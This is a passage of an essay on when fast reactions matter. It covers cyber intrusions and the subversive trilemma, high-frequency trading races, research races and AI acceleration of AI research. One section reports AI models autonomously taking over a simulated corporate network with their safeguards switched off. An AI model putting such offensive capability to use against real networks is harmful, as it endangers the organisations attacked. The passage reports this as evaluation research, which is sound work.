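| Dwell time, cases with the BRICKSTORM backdoor | Entry | Detection | 393 days (average) |

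Mandiant's figures come from targeted attacks that its consultants investigated, so they cover only cases that somebody noticed and thought serious enough to call for help. Attacks that a company's software stopped within a minute are probably missing, which raises the median. Spies whom nobody has found are also missing, which lowers it.

A short dwell time can also mean that the attack succeeded. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Median dwell time was 146 days in 2015, according to SecurityWeek, and some of the fall since then may reflect more ransomware rather than better detection. Organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves took about nine days, compared with 25 for those that heard about it from an outsider.

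Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, describes criminals optimising for immediate impact and spies optimising for persistence. Their incentives explain the difference. A ransomware group gets paid once, and only if it finishes before anyone stops it, so it benefits from working fast. If it faces a 5% chance of being stopped each hour, it succeeds about 60% of the time when the job takes ten hours and 90% when it takes two.

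A spy in a network collects material every day, such as diplomatic email or research that a rival state would need years to repeat, until the intrusion is discovered. If the chance of detection is 1% a day, access lasts 100 days on average. If the spy works more aggressively, doubling the daily take but tripling the risk, access lasts about 33 days and yields about 67 days' worth of material at the old rate, a third less than the slower approach.

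Spies therefore accept slow progress to stay hidden. Kutscher reports that they favour routers and similar devices at the edge of a network, which usually cannot run detection software. BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on such devices, routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups. Many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so after 393 days they have no record of how the intruder got in and may miss a route that is still open.

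Like the pilots in Vietnam who never saw their attacker, these victims did not know they were under attack. Responding an hour sooner after detection would shorten a 122-day intrusion by about 0.03%. Keeping logs for two years or monitoring the routers would help far more, and an organisation can take months to arrange either.

### The subversive trilemma

States also use intrusions for sabotage, which they may want to carry out at a particular moment. Maschmeyer (2021) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that a gain in the speed, intensity or control of such an operation tends to cause losses in the other two. Speed is how soon the operation produces its effect, and intensity is how large the effect is. Control is how far the attacker determines what happens, which includes staying hidden until the chosen moment.

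The trade-off arises because these operations rely on secretly exploiting someone else's system. An attacker has to learn how the system works without alerting its owner. Hurrying makes mistakes more likely, and a bigger effect usually requires access to systems that the owner guards more closely. If a government wanted to cut the power to a rival's capital and had two years to prepare, its hackers might learn the grid well enough to do it on a chosen night. With only a week, they might just manage to disable some websites, or release malware that spreads by itself and also hits the government's allies.

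Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, concludes that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. The evidence is a case study of the Russia-Ukraine conflict, in which cyber operations delivered limited value. One conflict cannot establish how strong the trade-off is elsewhere, and the theory describes only a tendency. According to Lawfare's review of Maschmeyer's later book, operations can often achieve only two of speed, intensity and control.

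Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that rating the value of such operations as low ignores several key factors. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, accepts the trade-off but blames much of US Cyber Command's slowness on its organisation. It argues that operations that could help in a crisis within hours take weeks or months because the command inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency. If so, quicker approvals would remove some of the delay, and only the rest comes from the difficulty of working in secret.

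### Do AI agents loosen the trade-off?

An AI agent might reduce that remaining delay by learning an unfamiliar system much faster than people can. The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which lets models attack simulated company networks. Its earlier test network was small and weakly defended, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to take it over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

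AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder network that December. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. AISI spent five months building it and did not deliberately leave a way in. The models were told to gain administrative control of the research domain, but not how to do it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

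Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. In separate tests with OpenAI, the security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 attack challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

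Several conditions in AISI's test favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can get the models to do. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI was there to respond to an alert. One important Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. But AISI noted that the models could have done better with a larger budget or a human guiding the agent.

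The models gained speed and a great deal of access, but the test did not measure how much control they would have lost in exchange, because nobody was watching and an agent could make any amount of noise without being detected.

In real attacks, the agents' weak point so far has been stealth. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the AI attack tools in circulation are fast, exhaustive and cheap, but noisy and so easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It warns that future tools may be built more for stealth.

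For now, then, agents seem to gain speed partly by giving up control, as the trilemma predicts. That loss of control matters less to a criminal with thousands of possible victims than to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry and may not get another chance if caught. If a $168 attempt succeeded only one time in twenty, each success would cost the criminal $3,360 on average, far less than many ransoms.

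Even these runs were slow enough for people to intervene. If an attack began at six in the evening and took the median 15.4 hours, it would end at about 9.24 the next morning. If it took 5 hours 18 minutes, as the fastest run did, it would end at 11.18 that night. A team on duty overnight would have had hours to respond if something had alerted it, but a team that worked office hours could have arrived to find the research domain lost.

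Autonomous agents could defend a network without waiting for a person, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's David Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is partly because a defending agent's mistake can cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, such as shutting down a hospital's records, whereas an attacker whose agent makes a mistake loses an attempt. An organisation can limit that risk by letting software disconnect a laptop automatically but requiring a person's approval before it touches anything critical.

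### What defenders can do beforehand

Patching, or installing a software maker's fix, closes a way in before anyone uses it. Segmentation divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. This gives defenders more time to respond, since the intruder has to get past more barriers and may set off an alarm at each. Backups make damage reversible, so a slow response does less lasting harm, although they don't help with stolen data. Attackers can also destroy the backups themselves. In one case that Help Net Security describes, they wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage. Mandiant therefore recommends copies that are offline or impossible to alter, and a separate environment for rebuilding.

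Zero Energy was a segmented network, and it still fell. Barriers gave the defence many hours, but there was no defender to use them.

In its November post, the NCSC judged that good practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. That is strong evidence that most victims of AI-assisted attacks were breached through neglect rather than slow reactions. But the judgement covers only attacks that somebody noticed, and the attackers mostly used cheap open models or resold access. A week later, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC called the models' performance a significant step up in capability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's new advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

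Patching quickly cannot prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists. CrowdStrike found that attackers had exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, presumably counting only those it knew had been exploited at all. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch came out, compared with 63 days after it in 2018.

Both findings are compatible with the NCSC's view, because an unknown flaw lets an intruder into a network but does not get them past segmentation, monitoring and offline backups. Patching is also useful after the first attacks. When attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint in 2025, at least two groups struck before the fix and three more afterwards. An organisation that patched at once could have kept out the last three.

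The number of patches is becoming a problem of its own. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. If a company had to spend an hour checking each of those fixes separately, the work would occupy about six people full time. Such a company needs to check more patches in the same time, since reacting quickly to any one of them would leave the rest waiting.

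### An imagined emergency patch

A single flaw can call for both kinds of defence. Suppose the makers of software that runs many websites release an emergency fix for a critical flaw. Word of the flaw has leaked early, and attackers with AI may learn to exploit it before most site owners install the fix. Some owners limit access to their sites in the meantime.

Owners of affected sites don't know how long they have before an attacker arrives. If one arrives within hours, an owner who installs the patch the same evening may escape an attack that hits an owner who spends three days testing it. Limiting access to the site gives an owner more time by keeping out attackers, though it also keeps out some visitors. Owners can do this immediately, without knowing how long they have, and undo it later.

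Suppose that five days pass and hardly anyone reports an attack. That suggests most sites that took three days to patch suffered no visible harm, and reacting faster would have changed the outcome for few of them. Their owners could not have known this on the first day, when the precautions were reasonable.

But five days of reports cover only attacks noticed in that time. A spy who used the flaw on the first day and stayed hidden for the median time would be discovered 122 days later. Installing the patch on the second day would not remove that spy, and a site that keeps its logs for 90 days would have deleted the record of the break-in about a month before discovering it.

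## What do the fastest traders win, and what can slower investors still win?

Share trading is far faster than air combat or network intrusion. On the London Stock Exchange in 2015, the winner of a race to trade at an out-of-date price most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, or millionths of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react, which is at least 25,000 times as long. Anyone who trades by hand therefore loses all of these races, but an investor who takes weeks to decide may never notice.

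### How a race works

An exchange keeps an *order book* for each share, which lists traders' current offers to buy or sell, with the price and number of shares for each. Each offer is a *quote*. If the best quote to buy is £10.00 and the best quote to sell is £10.02, somebody who wants to buy at once pays £10.02 and somebody who wants to sell at once gets £10.00. The firms that post the quotes earn the two-penny gap, called the *spread*, for standing ready to trade. A quote is *stale* when news has changed the share's value and the firm has not yet withdrawn the quote.

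Many shares trade on several exchanges. Suppose a burst of buying on one exchange lifts a share's price to £10.06 while a firm on another exchange is still offering 1,000 shares at £10.02. Every fast trading firm's computers detect the new price at nearly the same moment. Several of them send orders to buy at £10.02, and the firm that posted the quote sends a cancellation. The second exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's order arrives first, that buyer gets the shares for about £40 less than they are now worth, and everybody else gets a notice that they were too late. If the cancellation arrives first, the firm avoids the £40 loss.

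Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. The first firm to respond takes the whole prize, even though all the firms had the same information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) traced the prize to the exchange's rules. Because the exchange processes messages one by one, one firm must be first even if they all get the news at the same instant and own identical equipment. An exchange could change this by briefly delaying orders or by processing them in batches. Without such a change, if the firm that posted the quote races against five equally fast buyers, its cancellation arrives first only one time in six.

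### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market records contain only the trades and cancellations that succeeded, so they show who won a race but not who else was in it. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the exchange's message records, which also include failed attempts. The data contain about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest companies on the London market over nine weeks in autumn 2015. A single clock stamped each message as it reached the outer edge of the exchange's system, after which a firm can no longer speed it up.

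They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel quotes in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a response to it. The cutoff for this gap averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500. If messages had arrived at random, a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest London-listed companies, would have had about four such races a day. It actually had 537, or about one a minute.

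The races in one of these shares lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the day's trading by value. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner was losing money a second later because the price had moved against them.

Reaction speed decides these races by the test used so far, since a firm that saved 10 microseconds would often have won a race that it lost. A firm needs extreme speed to compete at all, but once it has that speed, chance also helps decide which races it wins. Six firms won 82% of the races, and in most races the first firm to fail was also one of those six. The most successful firm won 21% and was the first to fail in another 18%. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first still lost, because the exchange's own computers added small random delays.

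### Faster firms, same prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim had earlier studied two securities that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies: a futures contract and a fund whose shares trade like a company's. When the price of one moves before the other's, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the opportunities remained equally profitable. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that this trade alone was worth roughly $75 million a year.

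The prize did not shrink, because its size depends on how far the two prices jump apart, and speed only determines who collects it. A firm that kept its 2005 equipment would have lost nearly everything by 2011. If every firm had made the same improvement, each would have spent the money and had the same chance of winning as before. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm has to invest to avoid being picked off, although the firms would be better off if none did. This resembles the earlier technology-adoption example, where competition to be first removed the advantage of being first.

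Scheduled economic announcements show a similar pattern. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) reports that when a figure differs from what traders expected, prices of the same two S&P 500 securities react within five milliseconds, and fast traders make only about $19,000 per announcement in the fund and $50,000 in the futures. It also found that reactions had become faster in the preceding years, but profits had not grown. Firms know when the figure will come out, so they can program their response beforehand and only have to read the number when it appears.

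Newer data are limited. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found gaps of microseconds between events in Nasdaq futures on the CME, a Chicago-based exchange. The London races took place on the same timescale. Races are only the leading explanation for these gaps, because the exchange's public feed leaves out failed attempts. The 2026 survey still relies on the two studies by Budish and co-authors to describe the speed race. The London figures are therefore the best available, but they describe 2015, and Aquilina and colleagues noted in 2021 that traders had begun to measure the race in nanoseconds, or billionths of a second.

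### What it costs everybody else

A sniped firm loses money on its stale quote. To stay in business, it has to charge a wider spread on its other trades, so investors who never enter a race also pay. Aquilina and colleagues estimate this cost at 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points if only trades outside races bear it. A basis point is a hundredth of one per cent, so 0.53 basis points is 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. The total cost of crossing the spread, measured from the midpoint between the best quotes, was about 3.17 basis points, or £3.17 on the same trade, and would have been about 17% lower without latency arbitrage.

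How much this matters depends on how often an investor trades. The table assumes £10,000 per trade, 250 trading days a year and eight trades a day for an hourly trader. It leaves out commissions and taxes.

| Trades in a year | Cost of races | Whole cost of the spread | Cost of races as a share of £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.53 | £3.17 | 0.005% |
| 12 (monthly) | £6.36 | £38.04 | 0.06% |
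| 250 (daily) | £132.50 | £792.50 | 1.3% |
| 2,000 (hourly) | £1,060 | £6,340 | 10.6% |

Someone who trades once a year loses every race, at a total cost of 53 pence. Someone who trades hourly loses more than £1,000 a year to races, enough to wipe out the gains of most good years, and pays another £5,280 in spread that would be due even if nobody raced. If shares return 5% a year, or £500, an investor loses the whole return by trading about 158 times a year, or roughly three times a week. Eliminating latency arbitrage would raise that limit to about 189 trades. The hourly trader's main problem is trading too often, and slowness accounts for only a small part of the cost.

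These are averages for large companies in ordinary times. In the next 250 companies by size, the spread cost about 8 basis points and races cost about 0.8. A fund that trades £1 billion of shares pays about £53,400 because of races. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate from London to a worldwide total of about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They consider a 17% saving meaningful for large investors but think that ordinary households need not worry about the cost when planning their savings. They accept that electronic trading as a whole has made trading cheaper than it was on exchange floors.

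A narrower American study found a much smaller figure. The public feeds that combine prices from all US exchanges report a change about 1,128 microseconds after it happens, and fast firms buy direct feeds that reach them sooner. Bartlett and McCrary (2023) estimated how much traders could make from people whose trades used the slower prices. Across $3.7 trillion of trades in 2015 and 2016, the gross profit was $14.4 million, or about 0.04 basis points, partly because the slower price was still correct for 97% of the trades that used it. The London estimate covers any race for a stale quote, so the two results are compatible, but the American one suggests that one popular complaint about fast traders concerns a very small sum.

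Being slow costs the most for firms whose business is posting quotes. In London, firms outside the leading six supplied 58% of the shares traded in races but took only about 20%. They tried to cancel in about 8% of the races in which their quotes were at stake, compared with 35% for the leading six. Judged by prices ten seconds later, they lost about 1.9 basis points on quotes taken in races and earned about 0.15 on the rest, for a small overall loss. The leading six also lost money on quotes that others took in races.

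### Where a slow investor can win

The fastest traders race to act on news that everybody receives at once. An investor who has worked out something that others have not can act on it until somebody else works it out too. For example, a fund manager might spend three weeks on a company's accounts and conclude that its shares are worth 10% more than their price. If the manager is right and the market comes to agree, the gain is 1,000 basis points, while buying and later selling the shares costs about six. Taking another hour to approve the purchase does not reduce that gain unless a rival reaches the same conclusion in that hour.

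AI could shorten that window, since a rival's agents might do the same research in an afternoon. But an investor who uses AI only for advice could do the research just as quickly, and would lose only the time a person takes to approve the order.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010), a speech by the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, describes an afternoon when doing nothing was better than reacting quickly. At 2.40 p.m. the main share indexes began to fall. They lost more than 5% in five minutes, then recovered almost all of it in the next 90 seconds. The prices of 324 securities moved by more than 60%. SEC testimony from that May describes one stock that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again, so an owner who did not trade during the fall lost almost nothing.

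Many investors who did sell that afternoon sold through stop-loss orders they had already placed, which are instructions to sell if a share falls below a set price. Schapiro said the fall triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders between 2.30 and 3 p.m. As an illustration, if those orders had gone through at 10% below the day's closing prices, the sellers would have been more than $200 million worse off than if they had held on until the close.

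Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but only those priced at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2.40. If a share stood at $40 then, a sale at $16 was cancelled but one at $17 was not, and the person who sold at $17 lost $23 a share if the price recovered fully. When the American radio programme Marketplace (2011) interviewed Schapiro a year later, the interviewer mentioned listeners whose stop-loss orders had also left them with large tax bills.

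A stop-loss order lets a slow investor prepare a fast response. It failed that day because it relied on the market price as a sign that something was wrong with the investment, when the price had briefly stopped reflecting the investment's value. An order that also set a lowest acceptable price would have avoided the worst sales. Some of the fastest participants also stopped trading. Many of the programs that normally post quotes were set to withdraw after an abnormal price move, which left few buyers for the stop-loss orders.

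Investors who held on did better in this comparison partly because prices recovered. If prices had kept falling for a month, those with stop-loss orders would have done better, so one afternoon isn't enough to judge whether such orders are sensible. But on 6 May prices fell and recovered in less time than most people would need to find out what was happening, and investors who could wait didn't need to react.

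Not everyone can wait. An investor who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell during a fall because the lender demands repayment, and a firm that posts quotes risks having faster traders snipe its outdated ones for as long as it stays in that business. Most savers don't have to compete on speed, and if they do trade, each loss is a small fraction of the sum involved. The target of a cyberattack often can't opt out or count on its losses being that small. A hospital, for example, has to deal with an intrusion once it has begun, and a slow response may cost it far more than half a basis point.

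## Do research programmes reward quick reactions or a high rate of output?

In a research race, as in a trading race, whoever finishes first may take the whole prize, such as a patent or the credit for a proof, but a research race usually lasts months or years. When the startup Transmeta unveiled a low-power computer chip in January 2000, Intel promised to match it in the first half of 2001. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) cites the episode as an example of a firm trying to catch up with a rival. A week's hesitation by Intel's managers would have lengthened the response by about 2% at most.

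### Races in which nobody is ahead until somebody wins

In the simplest economic models of research, spending more raises a firm's chance of success per unit of time. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, gave each firm such a rate, *h*. If *H* is the sum of all the firms' rates, the chance that firm *i* has won by time *t* is (*h*ᵢ/*H*) × (1 − e^(−*Ht*)). The second factor is the chance that any firm has succeeded by then, which approaches one as time passes. A firm's chance of eventually winning is therefore its share of the total rate, *h*ᵢ/*H*.

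Suppose firms A and B each have a success rate of 0.2 a year, so each wins half the time. A then doubles its research staff, which raises its rate to 0.4. If B does nothing, A's chance of winning rises to two-thirds, and the discovery comes after 20 months on average. B can make the race even again by doubling its own staff. The table shows how B's chance of winning depends on how long it waits to do so.

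| B's delay in matching A | B's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 hour | 49.999% |
| 1 month | 49.2% |
| 1 year | 42.5% |
| B never matches A | 33.3% |

B loses almost 17 percentage points if it never matches A's rate, but less than one point if it takes a month to do so. Cutting B's delay from an hour to nothing would change the winner in about one race in 88,000.

Economists call this kind of model memoryless, because a firm that has searched for five years without success is no more likely to succeed next month than one that started this morning. No firm can build up a lead, so if B responds late, it loses only the chance of succeeding during the delay.

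The number of rivals affects how much each firm spends, though economists have disagreed about the direction. In Loury's model, each firm pays for its research at the start, and an extra rival makes each firm spend less because it is less likely to win. In Lee and Wilde's *Market structure and innovation* (1980), firms pay as they go until one succeeds. An extra rival makes each firm spend more, partly because the race will probably end sooner and the firm can stop paying. In both models, the discovery comes earlier when more firms compete because their combined success rate is higher.

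### When a small lead is enough

Real research teams learn from what they have already tried. Fudenberg and colleagues modelled this by letting a firm's success rate grow with its experience, and found that a tiny head start can deter rivals. Suppose one firm alone would expect to profit from pursuing a patent, but two firms that raced to the end would both expect to lose money. The leader is the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit from continuing even against a rival. From then on the leader will not quit, so the follower does better to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start to save its money, even if it is only a day behind.

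Reaction time matters more in another version of their model, in which firms see each other's work only after a delay. In each period a firm can quit, take one step at the normal pace or sprint two steps, without knowing what its rival is doing. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a normal step costs 10 and a sprint costs 30. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two steps away. If the leader always took the normal step, the follower would sprint and draw level, giving each an even chance of the prize. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader would have spent 20 more than it needed to. In equilibrium, each firm therefore sprints 40% of the time. Otherwise, the leader takes a normal step and the follower quits. The follower wins 12% of these races, and its expected profit is zero.

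If the leader could see a sprint as it began, it could sprint too, so the follower would not try. The leader would then always win, raising its expected profit from 70 to 90. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the follower races only if it is no more than one period's normal work behind. A firm six months behind may therefore still compete if firms learn about each other's progress every six months, but if they learn weekly, a firm more than a week behind gives up. Observing rivals quickly can therefore protect a lead in research, but a leader that needs a day to decide on its response loses little when a sprint lasts weeks.

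Other models also give the leader a large advantage. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The outcome depends on factors such as how much each side values the prize and how efficiently it makes progress. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added technological uncertainty. The follower then no longer had to quit, but the leader still worked harder than the follower, and both worked harder as the gap narrowed.

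Doraszelski doubts that followers usually fade away like this, and cites several empirical studies in which firms that were behind tried to catch up. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome before the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera had started well behind but completed a draft in 2000, and Doraszelski counts it as the winner. In his own model, the follower eventually works harder than the leader, because the leader can ease off while its accumulated knowledge keeps contributing to its chance of success.

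These models disagree about how long a lead lasts, but this matters less for reaction time, because a follower that catches up does so through months or years of extra work. Doraszelski's model also covers research by experiment, with bacterial cultures as the example. If a culture takes a month on average to give a result, a firm that keeps 200 of them growing gets about 200 results a month. A rival with 400 gets twice as many chances of a discovery, and the smaller firm cannot close that gap by reading each result an hour sooner.

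### The step that nobody can hurry

A firm can add more laboratory cultures, but it cannot make each one grow faster by thinking harder. Amdahl's law is the usual way to calculate how much this matters. If nobody can shorten a fraction *f* of a project's time, and AI makes all the remaining work *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*) times faster.

Suppose a project takes ten years, and three of those years are spent on physical experiments that cannot be sped up. If AI makes the other seven years' work ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 years. Even if AI makes that work instantaneous, the project still takes three years, so it can be at most 3.3 times faster.

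| Share of time that nobody can shorten | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.26 times | 3.33 times |
| 60% | 1.56 times | 1.66 times | 1.67 times |

If experiments that AI cannot speed up take 30% of a ten-year project, a team whose AI is ten times faster than human researchers finishes in 3.7 years. A rival whose AI is a hundred times faster finishes in 3.07 years, so the first team already has most of the gain available from faster AI. Both would gain more by skipping some of the experiments. If better theory let them skip half, the maximum speedup would rise from 3.3 times to about 6.7.

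Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed mix of work, but researchers can do more of whatever has become quicker. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, applied this point to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time and the other half had been a strict bottleneck, even instantaneous coding could only have doubled the amount of code they had a use for. Kwa therefore used a model in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, and estimated that each researcher's output had risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The true figure is lower if AI writes longer code for the same job or if much of the code is barely useful. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the modelling.

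### Mathematics and medicine

Almost no step in mathematics has to wait for the physical world. A proof is finished once somebody has found and checked it, and software can do much of the checking. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar award. AI has also settled hundreds of other important questions, some of which had occupied leading researchers for decades.

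If a mathematician had taken a day to put the question to the AI, the total time would have been 112 hours instead of 88. That delay matters only if a rival with an equally good system is working on the same problem. Such close races may become more common as AI shortens the work, since a day is a much larger part of a week than of a decade. Even then, researchers would have hours to decide whether to start, and they would gain more from a better system than from a quicker decision.

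Finding proofs is only part of mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. If mathematicians need years to absorb the new results and decide what to ask next, that work becomes the slowest step.

Drug development gains little from quick reactions, and the length of trials limits how much faster work elsewhere can speed it up. In a late-stage trial, researchers have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results. If they measure patients' health a year after treatment begins, they must follow the last patient to join for a full year, however quickly AI designed the drug. Suppose a programme takes ten years, six of them in trials. Making everything else instantaneous would make the programme at most 1.67 times as fast. If the company took an extra week to approve each of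 three trials, it would add three weeks, or about 0.6%, to the ten years.

AI could still raise a drug company's rate of output without shortening any trial. If better design raised the success rate from one candidate in ten to two in ten, the company would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials.

### AI research and the Anthropic assessment

AI research lies between the two. Its experiments run on computers and need no patients, but they take time and a lot of computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it.

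METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on how far AI has accelerated this work. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, staffing data, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models.

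METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of this estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a measured speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

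METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The benchmark estimate is easier to assess, but it mainly covers tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the harder parts of research.

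The company's reason for the redactions fits the models in which progress accumulates. Knowing what worked is part of a lead, and a rival that learns it can skip some experiments.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because some progress comes from growth in training compute instead. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, and experiment compute stays fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. AI would then have to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine.

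Tadepalli argues that compute probably did not stay fixed, because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute used for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, tripling labour alone makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast, and tripling experiment compute alone makes it about 1.6 times as fast. On either account, Anthropic sped up by increasing its rate of research output.

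Before the current AI boom, at least one research opportunity may have stayed open for two years. Patel describes AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that somebody could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years before its publication in 2017. If so, a team that took a week to approve the right experiment would still have had plenty of time. Nobody invented it sooner because nobody had tried the right combination of ideas, and a team that tested more combinations would have had a better chance of finding it.

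### Two forecasts

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of the argument is based on mathematics. Patel thinks a system that can work through huge numbers of well-defined problems will be even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies care mainly about whether a change makes a model better.

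In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other participant, puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The forecasts differ most over how soon AI could do all of the work. This matters because, by Amdahl's law, a project goes ten times faster if AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. That limit disappears once AI does everything and no physical wait remains. Patel's argument is strongest for cheap experiments with clear results. It is weaker when testing an idea requires an expensive training run, since a better researcher still has to wait for the run to finish.

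If Patel is right, laboratories with a higher rate of output could soon overtake those now ahead. A laboratory that is a year behind its rival but advances twice as fast will catch up in a year. If Erdil's median is right, people will still do some of the work for more than a decade, and the laboratories that organise the work well will keep an advantage.

### Using an answer and running a programme

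An advice-only actor can use a proof as it stands. A person reads it or runs it through a proof checker, then publishes it. A design for a chip or a molecule is also useful right away, although somebody still has to make and test it. In both cases the AI has done most of the work before anyone needs to act.

A programme of thousands of experiments needs people or AI to run them. Patel reports that by August 2026 Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. A laboratory that used AI only for advice would need people to lead that work.

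How many people a research programme needs depends on whether its experiments can run side by side. If a person takes ten minutes to set up and check each of 5,000 independent experiments, the work takes about 830 hours, or roughly two weeks for a team of ten. If an AI writes an ordinary program that runs all 5,000, a person can review the program and start the whole batch at once.

Running experiments in batches does not help when each one depends on the result of the last. Suppose a project needs 1,000 one-hour experiments in sequence. An autonomous agent that works around the clock finishes in about six weeks. A person who works eight hours a day, five days a week, and leaves one experiment running each night completes nine a day and needs about 22 weeks. The laboratory could close most of that gap by hiring people to work in shifts. If each experiment lasted a week, one person could start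 a new one every Monday morning and keep pace with the agent.

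## Can quicker decisions speed up an industrial build-up?

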